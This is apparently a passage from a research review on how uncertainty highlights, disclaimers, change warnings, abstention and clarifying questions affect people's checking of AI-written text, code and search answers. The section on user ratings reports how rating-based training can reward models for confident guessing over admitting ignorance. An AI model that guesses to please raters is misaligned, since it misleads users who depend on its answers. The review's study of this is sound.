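Programmers finished significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones. They also finished faster with the edit-based highlights than with none, but that difference was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid some of the effect, because 70% of programmers ran out of time without highlights or with the probability-based ones, compared with 44% with the edit-based ones.

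The code shows why the two methods differed. In a task to convert numbers to base 7, Codex had added an unnecessary "0" to every result. The edit-based method highlighted only that "0". The probability-based method highlighted correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", which begin new pieces of code. At these points a model can continue in several valid ways, so no single continuation has a very high probability. In another task, Codex had written "end", a command that doesn't exist in the required programming language. The probability-based method missed this error because the model had given "end" a high probability.

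Programmers left 53.5% of the tokens in the edit-based set unchanged without highlights and 35.3% with them. For the improbable tokens, highlighting made almost no difference (76.8% unchanged without highlights and 73.9% with them). So highlights led programmers to change a token only when they could also see a reason to.

This was close to the best case for edit-based highlights, because the researchers built them from corrections to the same code. A general tool would have to predict edits to text that nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that companies could train one on the edits users already make to AI-written code, but they point out that users don't edit errors they fail to notice. This is a serious limitation where people over-trust the assistant. If most doctors leave a dangerous omission in a drafted reply, a tool trained on their edits won't highlight that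 passage. It would also highlight matters of taste, because people often change correct text to suit their own style.

### Marks on words and on reasoning steps

Highlighting single words can make people agree with an assistant more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 192 Americans, nearly all with a university degree, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. They saw answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong, and could open the links in the answers or use a search panel beside them. A control group saw no sign of uncertainty, and three other groups saw uncertainty expressed at different levels of detail.

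| | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Opened a link | 55.7% | no significant change | 31.8% | no significant change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | no significant change | 24.7% | no significant change |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

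Word-level marks raised agreement with the AI by about 6 percentage points when it was right and by 6 or 11 points when it was wrong, depending on which of the paper's two slightly different sets of figures is correct. Either way, the marks didn't help people separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers interpret the marks as a form of local reassurance, presumably because a few red words make the rest of an answer look sound. On yes-or-no questions, the "yes" or "no" itself may have had little red on it even when it was wrong.

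Marks on the reasoning steps had a different effect. People who saw them agreed with the AI about as often as the control group did, but checked outside sources much less and more often said they had based their decision on the AI's answer. They spent about as long on each question, so they may have used the time to study the display. The researchers suggest that people treated this as a substitute for checking elsewhere. If so, that is risky, because the same model produced both the answer and the scores. It didn't visibly lower accuracy here, but outside checking may not have helped much on these questions. One participant who reported searching carefully and feeling very confident got only half of them right.

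None of the three displays improved accuracy or saved time. It is harder to attribute the differences in behaviour to the level of detail, because the displays also differed in how the scores were produced and how they were shown. The word-level scores came from token probabilities and appeared as red shading, with a slider to hide the fainter marks. For the reasoning steps, the researchers asked the model to split its answer into a main claim with arguments for and against it, then to score each part. Participants saw these as a diagram of connected boxes rather than as marks in the text. The score for the whole answer was a figure the model itself stated, shown as a bar.

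The researchers defend these choices by saying that each level of detail calls for its own method in practice. This makes the displays realistic, but the study compares three complete designs, so it can't isolate the effect of the level of detail. A diagram of arguments, for example, might have reduced outside checking even without scores, because it looked thorough. Researchers could isolate the effect by computing a score for each claim in a text, then showing the same scores either claim by claim or as a single average.

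### Warnings about new information

An editing tool doesn't need a good confidence estimate if it flags every piece of information that the assistant adds, whether or not it is likely to be wrong. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes an editor of this kind, called InkSync. The writer asks a chatbot for changes, which appear in the document as underlined suggestions that the writer can accept or dismiss one at a time. If the model labels a suggestion as introducing new information, the writer sees a warning and can click to get a list of web searches for checking it. The tool also records everything the assistant contributed, so that someone can audit the document later.

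To test the warnings, the researchers had 35 people adapt travel emails to destinations they probably didn't know well, such as Madagascar. They instructed the model to insert subtle errors into every other reply. Participants spent six minutes editing one email without the warnings and six minutes editing another with them.

| Average per email | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate edits suggested | 2.5 | 3.1 |
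| Inaccurate edits suggested | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Checks started | 0 | 2.1 |
| Share of inaccurate edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

The warnings and the ready-made list of searches nearly doubled the share of errors that people kept out of the email, but more than half of the errors still got in. The paper's introduction describes the improvement as a 44% reduction in the number of inaccurate edits accepted, but that number fell from 2.3 to 1.7, or by about a quarter.

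The study doesn't report how many accurate suggestions people dismissed, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from better judgment and how much from greater caution. Participants also seem to have done the task without warnings first, so some may have become more careful by the second email because they had already noticed errors. The ratings afterwards suggest participants knew the assistant was unreliable.

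In a third task, participants audited an email from one of the earlier tasks and marked each of the assistant's contributions as verified, incorrect or uncertain. People prevented or detected 73% of the errors with warnings during editing and an audit afterwards, which implies that the auditors found about half of the errors the editors had left in. For an important document, a second reader with a list of what the assistant added could therefore help more than further improving the warnings, though it also takes that person's time.

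A check took 44 seconds on average, and 80% took less than a minute. Participants started about two checks per email, so if these took the average time, checking would have used roughly a minute and a half of the six minutes. This estimate is uncertain because most of the 500 or so timed checks must have come from the audits. Every task had the same time limit, so the study can't show how much longer an email would take to finish with the warnings.

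Flagging new information has two advantages over highlighting doubtful words. A model can more easily detect that a restaurant wasn't in the original email than determine whether the restaurant still exists. The flag also covers errors the model makes with high confidence, which any method based on the model's own confidence will miss. But it covers new information that is true as well. About half of the suggestions in this study were wrong, whereas in an earlier study by Laban and colleagues, with no planted errors, only 12% of 200 finished emails contained a major factual error that the researchers could find. In ordinary use, a writer would therefore do many more checks for each serious error found. The method also suits editing better than drafting. If the assistant writes the whole text from a one-line request, nearly everything in it is new and would be flagged.

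### What people infer from unmarked text

Highlights can also do harm by making the rest of the text look safe. Suppose a writer would catch a third of the errors in an unmarked draft, as the doctors did on average. With highlights, the same writer catches 80% of the errors that are marked but only 10% of those that aren't. If the tool marks half of the errors, the writer catches 45% of all errors, which is an improvement. If it marks only a fifth, the writer catches 24%, which is worse than having no highlights.

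More generally, highlights reduce errors only when

*s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) × *u* > *b*,

where *s* is the share of errors that the tool marks, *m* and *u* are the shares of marked and unmarked errors that the writer catches, and *b* is the share the writer would catch without highlights. In this example, the tool has to mark more than a third of the errors. If the writer still read the unmarked text as carefully as before, *u* would equal *b*, and any tool that helped with the errors it marked would reduce the total.

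The main question is therefore whether highlights make people less careful with unmarked text. Several programmers in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues said in interviews that they took the absence of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted."

Their edits don't clearly show the same thing. Edit-based highlights seem to have led programmers to edit the marked tokens more without editing the others less. Programmers left 87.1% of the unmarked tokens unchanged, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when there were no highlights. That gap isn't clear evidence of false reassurance, because the second figure includes the tokens that most needed editing. Without those tokens, the published averages imply that programmers left roughly 87% unchanged even when there were no highlights.

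The base-7 task is a more direct test, because the code also failed to handle one special case, and highlights can't mark missing code. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights removed the extra "0" but overlooked the missing case, as did three of ten with probability-based highlights and two of eleven with none. These numbers are too small to show a difference. The programmers who made this mistake submitted their code after an average of 6.8 minutes with edit-based highlights and 7.5 minutes without highlights. Those with edit-based highlights may have stopped looking once they had removed the highlighted "0", or they may only have found it faster.

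Outside programming, the rise in agreement with word-level marks is consistent with false reassurance, as is the slight rise in acceptance of unhedged errors in the earlier experiment on an AI collaborator. None of this evidence is strong. When a tool colours only doubtful passages, text it has checked and found sound looks the same as text it hasn't checked. Marking the two differently can reduce the risk of false reassurance. For omissions, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest margin notes beside places where something is likely to be missing.

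### Permanent warnings

People may stop noticing a warning they see all the time. Bo and colleagues raise this possibility about their own disclaimer, comparing it to "alarm fatigue", in which people exposed to many false alarms learn to ignore them. Their experiment couldn't test this because participants saw the disclaimer only four times, and half of them finished the session in under ten minutes. The experiment measured the effect of a new warning, while the warning under a commercial chat window may have been there for years.

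A disclaimer that appears with every answer will probably lose its effect over time, as a hedge on every answer would. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a user who follows the disclaimer and checks every answer will find no error in about 19 of 20 checks. A user who learns to ignore the disclaimer is right that most answers carrying it are correct, but may then miss the one that is wrong.

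Many users already know what a general disclaimer would tell them. In the experiment with medical questions, the control group saw no uncertainty message but still opened links on more than half of the questions. Many participants said they checked because they knew, often from experience, that AI could be wrong. A reminder that the assistant makes mistakes adds little for these people, although less educated or less experienced users might need it more.

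Bo and colleagues suggest a disclaimer may work best for new users or for tools people use only occasionally. For regular users, they propose varying the warning within the conversation or showing it only when errors are especially likely. A disclaimer that appears selectively is a form of hedge and, like any hedge, depends on a confidence signal.

People can come to ignore highlights too, even though highlights change from one text to the next. One programmer recalled seeing a probability-based highlight every two or three lines and said he had dismissed them all as noise, in a task that lasted ten minutes at most. Some people who saw word-level marks on medical answers also called them visual noise, while others found that the marks drew attention to what needed checking. Programmers wanted fewer marks, preferably on whole lines or blocks of code, with an explanation of what might be wrong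 and a way to adjust the sensitivity. They preferred shading to exact percentages. When the model's uncertainty was so high that highlights would cover much of the code, they preferred to get no suggestion.

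## What users do when the assistant declines

When an assistant declines to answer, the user has no wrong answer to follow but still has the question. A writer whose assistant leaves out a doubtful citation may find a genuine one, drop the claim, guess, or ask another chatbot. Whether the finished work contains fewer errors depends on which of these the writer does.

Researchers often use past data to estimate the benefit of letting an assistant decline some cases, assuming that people handle those cases as well as they would have without an assistant. Experiments suggest that people sometimes do better than this and sometimes worse.

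### Declining when the answer is probably wrong

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the assumption with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, many of which contain no animal. Their model classified photographs by whether they showed an animal, and passed to a person the roughly 1% whose scores fell in a range where it was less reliable. It was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it passed on.

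The researchers showed 198 people 80 of the passed-on photographs, chosen so that the model was wrong on half of them. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. The last two figures in the table are approximate because they come from published averages.

| Message with the photograph | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI declined | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
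| The AI declined, but here is its prediction | about 59% |

People did best when they learned that the AI had declined but not what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants concentrated harder because they took the message as a sign that the photograph was difficult. The researchers didn't record how long participants took, so they couldn't check this.

Adding the prediction removed most of the benefit. This matters for chatbots because they often decline and guess in the same sentence. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, gives the example "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." A user who gets this reply has a guess to follow, like the participants who saw the fourth message.

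Compared with no message, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and a right one raised it by 5.1. By the formula used earlier for hedges, hiding the predictions improves accuracy only if more than about 37% of them are wrong. The model was wrong on about 42% of all the photographs it passed on, so outside the experiment hiding its predictions would have raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Telling people that the AI had declined might add a few more percentage points.

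Even with the best message, people did only 12 points better than chance, partly because they and the model found the same photographs difficult. Without seeing its predictions, they were right on about 66% of the photographs the model got right and 51% of those it got wrong. A writing assistant may have the same problem, since a fact too obscure for the model is often too obscure for the writer. But the writer can look the fact up, while the participants had only the photograph. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their specific results to hold for other data or other uses.

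*Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) found a larger benefit from declining. In the study, 108 people decided whether phrases from shoppers' descriptions referred to a laptop or a jacket. Ten of the 30 phrases were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". The group that saw correct suggestions from the software for these ten phrases labelled 76% of them correctly, compared with 42% for the group that saw wrong suggestions and 69% for the group for which the software declined.

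Declining raised accuracy by 27 points where the suggestion would have been wrong and lowered it by 7 where it would have been right, though that drop could be due to chance. On these figures, declining improves overall accuracy if more than about 21% of the withheld suggestions would have been wrong. No group worked without the software, so the experiment can't show whether people did as well on the declined phrases as they would have alone.

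Of the people who saw wrong suggestions, 56% said that the suggestions hadn't influenced them. One advantage of declining over a warning is therefore that people can't follow a suggestion they never see, whereas a warning helps only if they notice it and act on it.

All three groups rated the software about equally competent and trustworthy. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that declining doesn't damage a system's credibility. But giving wrong suggestions didn't damage it either, so participants may have been poor judges of the software.

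### When only part of the answer is missing

A writing assistant will usually decline only part of a request, and people may misread the omission. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues studied this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of these. For each condition, they decided whether to give the standard treatment.

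Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw the AI's predictions for all three conditions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, and included the correct predictions to make the system less perfect. About 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong, which is probably much better than a real confidence signal would achieve.

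The table covers only the decisions for which the researchers had marked the AI's prediction to be withheld.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but missed treatment remained as common as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. Overall accuracy recovered less than half of what it had lost. Even this partial recovery is uncertain, because the main analysis compares each AI group with the cases without AI but doesn't compare the two AI groups with each other.

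Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the AI showed no prediction for a condition, clinicians took this as a sign that the patient didn't have it. The clinicians had ticked a box confirming that a missing prediction didn't indicate whether the AI had rated the condition as present, so if this explanation is right, the instruction wasn't enough. Alternatively, the displayed predictions may have drawn attention to the conditions they covered and away from the others. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the missed treatments.

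When the AI declined, missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice and by 2 points among the 78 who had. Experience may teach people what a declined answer means, but the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians, and the researchers didn't statistically test the difference between the two increases.

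These results suggest that when an assistant leaves something out, it should say what the user needs to fill in. Suppose it drafts a doctor's reply to a patient and isn't sure whether the symptoms are urgent. If it leaves that part out, or adds only that it can't comment, the doctor may conclude that nothing more is needed. A note in the draft such as "Decide here whether the patient needs to be seen today" is harder to mistake for reassurance, though none of these experiments tested such notes.

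### Whether people trust the remaining answers more

If an assistant declines when it is unsure, the answers it does give should be more reliable, so users would have good reason to trust them more. Nahar and colleagues found no sign that people make this inference. They had 599 people rate 18 responses to general questions on topics such as health, law and finance. One group saw no declined answers, two groups saw two, and two groups saw four. People rated true answers as more accurate than hallucinations, but they didn't rate the assistant's answers as more accurate, or think it was more confident in them, when it sometimes declined than when it never did.

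Participants in this experiment were right not to assume that an assistant that declined some questions was more accurate on the rest. The researchers made half of the answers wrong in every group, with 9 of 18 wrong when the assistant never declined, 8 of 16 when it declined twice, and 7 of 14 when it declined four times. If the assistant had declined four questions that it would have got wrong, 9 of its 14 answers (64%) would have been right, and people might have noticed the improvement. The experiment shows that people don't assume an assistant is selective just because it sometimes declines, but not how they would respond to one that was. The researchers also measured only ratings, so the results don't show whether declining changed what anyone did with an answer.

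Wolczynski and colleagues measured behaviour in an experiment where 455 people made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their choice. The AI gave one group advice every time, but showed the other group "No advice available." on two randomly chosen decisions out of the middle four. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers compared how often people switched to the recommended option. The researchers counted participants as experts if they rated their own financial skills highly, whatever their actual ability.

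| | Always advised | Sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted, self-perceived experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Advice accepted, others | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden, self-perceived experts (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden, others (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Declining had a significantly more positive effect on how often self-perceived experts accepted advice than on how often other people did. Acceptance fell slightly among the others, but this could be due to chance. Declining seems to have stopped the self-perceived experts from losing interest in the advice. Among those whose first choice was wrong, people who always got advice and people who sometimes didn't accepted it at similar rates before the AI first declined (56.7% and 60.6%). Afterwards, the rates were 41.4% and 67.2%.

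The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's recommendations against one's own opinion. The experts reported less mental burden when the AI sometimes declined, but in the researchers' analysis, this explains only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance. Participants also reported their burden at the end, so those who had ignored the advice may have found it more tiresome in retrospect.

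The experiment shows that some people become more receptive to advice when they get less of it. It can't show that declining reduces over-trust, because every decision had two good options and the AI always recommended one of them, so nobody could follow wrong advice. Being more receptive is useful for people who had been rejecting good advice, but it could also lead them to accept more wrong advice if the assistant still made mistakes.

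In an exploratory analysis, declining also had a more positive effect on the experts' final accuracy than on the other participants' (p = .036). Wolczynski and colleagues take this to mean that the experts became more accurate, but the test only compares the two effects, so a fall in accuracy among the other participants could produce the same result.

Because the assistant declined at random, the researchers could study how people experience an assistant that is sometimes silent, separately from any particular rule for when to decline. However, they told participants that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help. In ordinary use, people might eventually notice if an assistant's silences were unrelated to the question's difficulty.

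### Bare refusals, reasons and partial answers

In a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues, people often found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave a reason or redirected them. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways chatbots decline, cites this study.

Nahar and colleagues found that giving a reason for declining helps only when the assistant seldom declines. Some participants saw just "I'm unable to answer that question", while others were also told that the assistant had found too little information or conflicting information. When the assistant declined two of 18 questions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the declined answers from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it declined four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. The researchers interpret this as showing that explanations have a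 limited effect when an assistant often fails to answer. But participants who were given reasons for four declined answers saw each of the two reasons twice, and a stock phrase may sound less sincere the second time. Reasons specific to each question might work better.

The researchers had assigned the reasons as part of the experiment's design, so the reasons weren't true. A true reason can also help the user decide what to do next. If the assistant found conflicting sources, the user can compare them, and if it found nothing, the user may need a specialist database. The experiment measured only how people felt about the reasons, not whether they used them.

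*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared ways of declining in a study of 480 people, who preferred partial answers with safe general information to outright refusals, whether or not the refusals were explained. That study and the one by Wester and colleagues mostly concern policy refusals, and the results may not transfer to abstention. A policy refusal may make users feel accused of bad intentions, and general information can soften that, but it is little help to someone who needs a citation for a manuscript.

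### Clarifying questions

An assistant can also ask for more information before it answers. This helps when the request leaves out a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in the earlier question about medicine, but not when the model itself lacks the knowledge. If the assistant isn't sure whether an article exists, asking the writer which aspect of sleep interests them won't resolve that uncertainty.

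Clarifying questions can even make people less careful with the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant to plan everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat. Each task had three firm requirements, which stayed on screen. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant's plan then followed those preferences. In two of every three tasks, the plan broke one of the requirements.

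| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the plan | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions raised acceptance of correct plans by 15 percentage points and of faulty ones by 13. People became more willing to accept both kinds of plan, but hardly better at telling them apart. They were also more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better, although their general trust in it didn't change.

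It was reasonable for participants to accept more of the correct plans, because the plans now suited their preferences. The better fit may also partly explain why they accepted more of the faulty plans, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the questions themselves. But participants who answered questions accepted 60% of the plans with an error in a part they had answered a question about, and 43% of the plans with an error elsewhere, which suggests that the questions gave false reassurance. For example, the assistant might ask whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend a suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week. Because they had told the assistant what they wanted from that part of the plan, they may have assumed that it had got the rest of that part right too.

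The shorter reading time excludes the time people spent answering the questions, so it doesn't measure time saved on the whole task. A clarifying question is still the right response when the assistant can't answer without more information. But users may need a reminder to check the original requirements afterwards, especially the parts they have just discussed.

### Leaving, retrying and asking elsewhere

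Records of real conversations show that some people leave after a refusal and others try again. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two public collections of chatbot conversations to estimate how often refusals drive people away. Because language models respond with some randomness, they can refuse one person's request and answer a nearly identical one from someone else. The study compares such cases to estimate how a refusal affects the chance that the user sends another message.

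Kireyev got precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and collection. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, with the largest fall for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. The estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was positive, at about 8 points, but could easily be due to chance. Kireyev attributes it to persistent users who retried the request.

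If a refusal drives some users away and leads an equal number to retry, these averages will show no effect. A rephrased request, a complaint and a change of subject all count as continuing. The logs don't record what people did after leaving, such as answering the question themselves or opening another chatbot. The analysis covers only requests with some sign of risky content, so most of the refusals were probably policy refusals. People may be more or less persistent when an assistant says it doesn't know.

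Users can sometimes get around a declined answer by asking again. A user who adds a missing detail may get a better answer, but one who only rewords the question may get the guess that the assistant first withheld. If an assistant declines a doubtful question 70% of the time, a user who asks three times has about a 66% chance of getting an answer, assuming the attempts are independent. Repeating the question doesn't make the answer more reliable, and the user may not realize this.

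In the earlier coverage example, a model cut its wrong answers from 200 to 100 by declining 150 of 1,000 questions. If users accept every answer it gives, the number of errors in their finished work depends on what they do about the 150 questions it declined.

| What users do with the declined questions | Errors in the finished work | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 100 | 150 |
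| Look them up and get 90% right | 115 | 0 |
| Answer alone and get half right | 175 | 0 |
| Ask another assistant, which gets a third right | 200 | 0 |

In the last row, declining achieves nothing because the second assistant does no better on these questions than the first would have. This could realistically happen, since assistants learn from much of the same text and can fail on the same questions, as three of them did when asked about Monica's vehicle. An assistant that declines could reduce the risk by linking to a library catalogue or a database, so that looking up the answer is as easy as asking another chatbot.

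### How user ratings can favour guessing

Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings, so users' dislike of declined answers can affect what a model learns. Nahar and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. One reply is "State College", which is wrong, and the other is that the model isn't confident enough to answer. The user may suspect the first is wrong but still prefer it because it is concrete. A model trained on many such preferences can learn to guess instead of declining.

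Users' satisfaction ratings show how strong the pressure to guess could be. The published averages imply scores of about 3.75 for true answers and 3.0 for hallucinations. The best-liked declined answers, which were rare and came with a reason, scored 1.91, more than a point below hallucinations. A model that maximized these ratings would guess even if it were certain to be wrong. The ratings therefore favor guessing more than benchmarks that give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

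Users also disfavored refusals outside the laboratory. Kireyev cites a 2025 study by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Responses that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, compared with 36% for ordinary responses. These were policy refusals, so the penalty for admitting ignorance may differ.

It is uncertain how much this pressure affects current assistants. Participants in the experiment rated answers to questions the researchers had chosen, and they had no use for the answers. Developers can also reward abstention directly or employ raters who check facts. *Let Them Down Easy!* also found that reward models, which predict people's ratings, favored different ways of declining than users did.

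The timing of a rating probably also matters. Participants rated each answer as soon as they saw it, without learning whether it was true. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, trust fell sharply once people learned that an answer was wrong. A writer who rates a paragraph highly might rate it very differently after an editor fails to find the source it cites. Developers could better measure the harm from guessing if they collected ratings after people had used the answers, though many users never discover the error.

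People may also penalize declining less when they rate a whole session than when they rate single answers. When Nahar and colleagues asked people to evaluate the assistant after all 18 responses, the five groups' ratings didn't differ significantly, even though people had strongly disliked the individual refusals. People who scored high on a questionnaire measuring the need for definite answers were the exception. They rated the assistant that never declined 0.41 points higher on average than those that did, and they were worse than other participants at telling true answers from hallucinations.

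## Time on task: what checking costs and when a warning repays it

A warning is worth following only if the harm from the errors it helps a writer remove would outweigh the time spent checking. In an invented example, an assistant drafts a text with 100 claims, 10 of which are wrong. Checking a claim takes two minutes and always reveals any error. Checking all of them takes 200 minutes and leaves no errors. If the assistant flags 20 claims, including 7 of the 10 wrong ones, checking only those 20 takes 40 minutes and leaves 3 errors.

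If a check takes *t* minutes and a claim has a probability *q* of being wrong, the writer spends an average of *t*/*q* minutes for each error found. Checking is worthwhile if the harm from an error, measured in minutes, is greater than that, ignoring the time needed to correct the error. A check takes 2 minutes and 35% of the flagged claims are wrong, so the threshold for checking one is about 6 minutes of harm (2 ÷ 0.35). Only 3 of the 80 unflagged claims are wrong, so their threshold is about 53 minutes. Without flags, every claim has a 10% chance of being wrong and the threshold is 20 minutes.

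Flags are therefore most useful when an error would waste a moderate amount of time. The writer should check nothing if an error would waste less than 6 minutes, as a wrong date in an internal email might, and everything if it would waste more than 53. An invented case in a court filing does far more harm than that, so a lawyer should look up every citation and use flags only to decide which to look up first. Flags help most when an error would waste 20 minutes. The writer then loses 200 minutes by checking either everything or nothing, but only 100 by checking just the flagged claims, with 40 spent on checks and 60 lost to the three remaining errors.

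### Less precise flags and writers who ignore them

The result depends heavily on how well the flags separate wrong claims from right ones.

| Flags | Minutes to check them | Errors left | Checking a flagged claim pays if an error costs more than | Checking an unflagged claim pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 flags, 7 errors among them | 40 | 3 | 6 minutes | 53 minutes |
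| 40 flags, 7 errors among them | 80 | 3 | 11 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 20 flags, 4 errors among them | 40 | 6 | 10 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 20 flags, 2 errors among them | 40 | 8 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

In the second row, the assistant flags twice as many claims but no more errors, so the writer spends twice as long checking for the same result. In the last row, the flags are no better than picking 20 claims at random.

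A writer who checks only half of the flagged claims in the first row spends 20 minutes and leaves 6.5 errors on average. Each error found still takes about 6 minutes, but the writer removes only half as many. Flags can also increase errors if they lead a writer who would have checked everything to check only the flagged claims. That writer saves 160 minutes and leaves 3 errors, or one error for every 53 minutes saved. The time saved may justify those errors in a newsletter but not in a contract.

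Measuring an error's harm in minutes also leaves out who bears it. If a doctor sends a faulty reply, much of the harm falls on the patient. Someone who counts only their own time will check less than they should, even if the assistant's warnings are perfectly accurate.

### AI search compared with ordinary search

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) measured both time and errors in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. They asked 90 people to choose five times between two sport utility vehicles for a delivery business. The right choice was the vehicle with more cargo space relative to its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others used an AI search tool that gave direct answers without links.

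The first four pairs were routine. The fifth included a Toyota 4Runner. The AI tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomiest vehicle look like the smallest.

| | Ordinary search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per choice | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Searches per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct, routine pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct, misleading pair | 93% | 47% |
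| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

AI search halved task time without lowering accuracy on the routine pairs, but it halved accuracy on the misleading pair. The tool ran on the long-outdated GPT-3.5, so its error rate is a poor guide to current tools, and people's reaction to its errors is more informative.

The tool gave 27 of its 51 users a wrong answer, and all 27 missed the error and chose the wrong vehicle. The 47% figure reflects the other 24, who had received correct answers, in many cases because they had put the question in their own words or made at least four searches. Most of those who got a wrong answer from a single search had pasted in the question as written. Users of the two tools rated them about equally reliable, so the AI users probably didn't know they had been misled.

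These results allow a rough estimate of when the faster tool is worth using. AI search saved 1.8 minutes per choice and lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points on the misleading pair. If one choice in five is misleading, as in the experiment, the tool saves about 20 minutes for each additional wrong choice. If one in 20 is misleading, it saves about 78 minutes. Most businesses would lose more than 78 minutes by buying the wrong vehicle, but someone who chooses the wrong recipe might lose less. Ordinary search had an advantage in this task because many web pages compare pairs of cars directly. It would probably be slower for a question that no single page answers.

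### Colour-coded confidence

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning could prevent the errors without using up the time saved. They gave 120 people the AI tool and three pairs of vehicles, the last of which was misleading. One group saw plain answers. Another saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw more probable measurements in green. The tool now ran on GPT-3, an even older model, because the researchers needed its token probabilities.

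| | Plain | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, misleading pair | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Searches, misleading pair | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Searches per choice, routine pairs | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Highlighting at least doubled accuracy on the misleading pair, but it also made people significantly slower there, mostly because they searched again. People made about three extra searches for each additional correct choice with red only, and more than four with both colours. On the routine pairs, the red-only group was not significantly slower than the group with plain answers, while the group with both colours was slightly slower. Red alone therefore seems to have slowed people mainly where there was an error to find, as a good warning should.

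But the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers had given the model the true measurements for everything except the first search on the misleading pair. The error therefore tended to appear in red, and a second search was likely to correct it. An assistant in ordinary use may repeat its mistake when asked again. The tool also coloured only the measurements, the facts that decided the choice. That may be why highlighting worked better here than in the experiments where it marked improbable words of any kind.

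Many people still didn't check. In the two groups that saw highlights, 31 people began the misleading pair by asking for the full comparison, and only 15 of them made a useful follow-up search. On the previous pair, where the answer was right, 5 of 24 did. People with highlights also rated the experience slightly lower. The differences were not statistically significant, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate dislike.

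### Steps that slow people down

Another approach, which requires no estimate of the model's confidence, is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the cognitive forcing functions described earlier in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did. But people tended to trust and like a design less when they performed better with it. The functions also mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy thinking hard, so they may do least for users inclined to accept a draft without much thought.

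People don't always find these steps a burden. In the writing experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, participants who answered questions about the AI's plan reported about the same workload as the control group. Participants also found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, although the what-if group accepted faulty output most often. How useful a question feels is evidently a poor sign of whether it helps people find errors. Reported workload also doesn't measure time, since a question can take time without feeling tiring.

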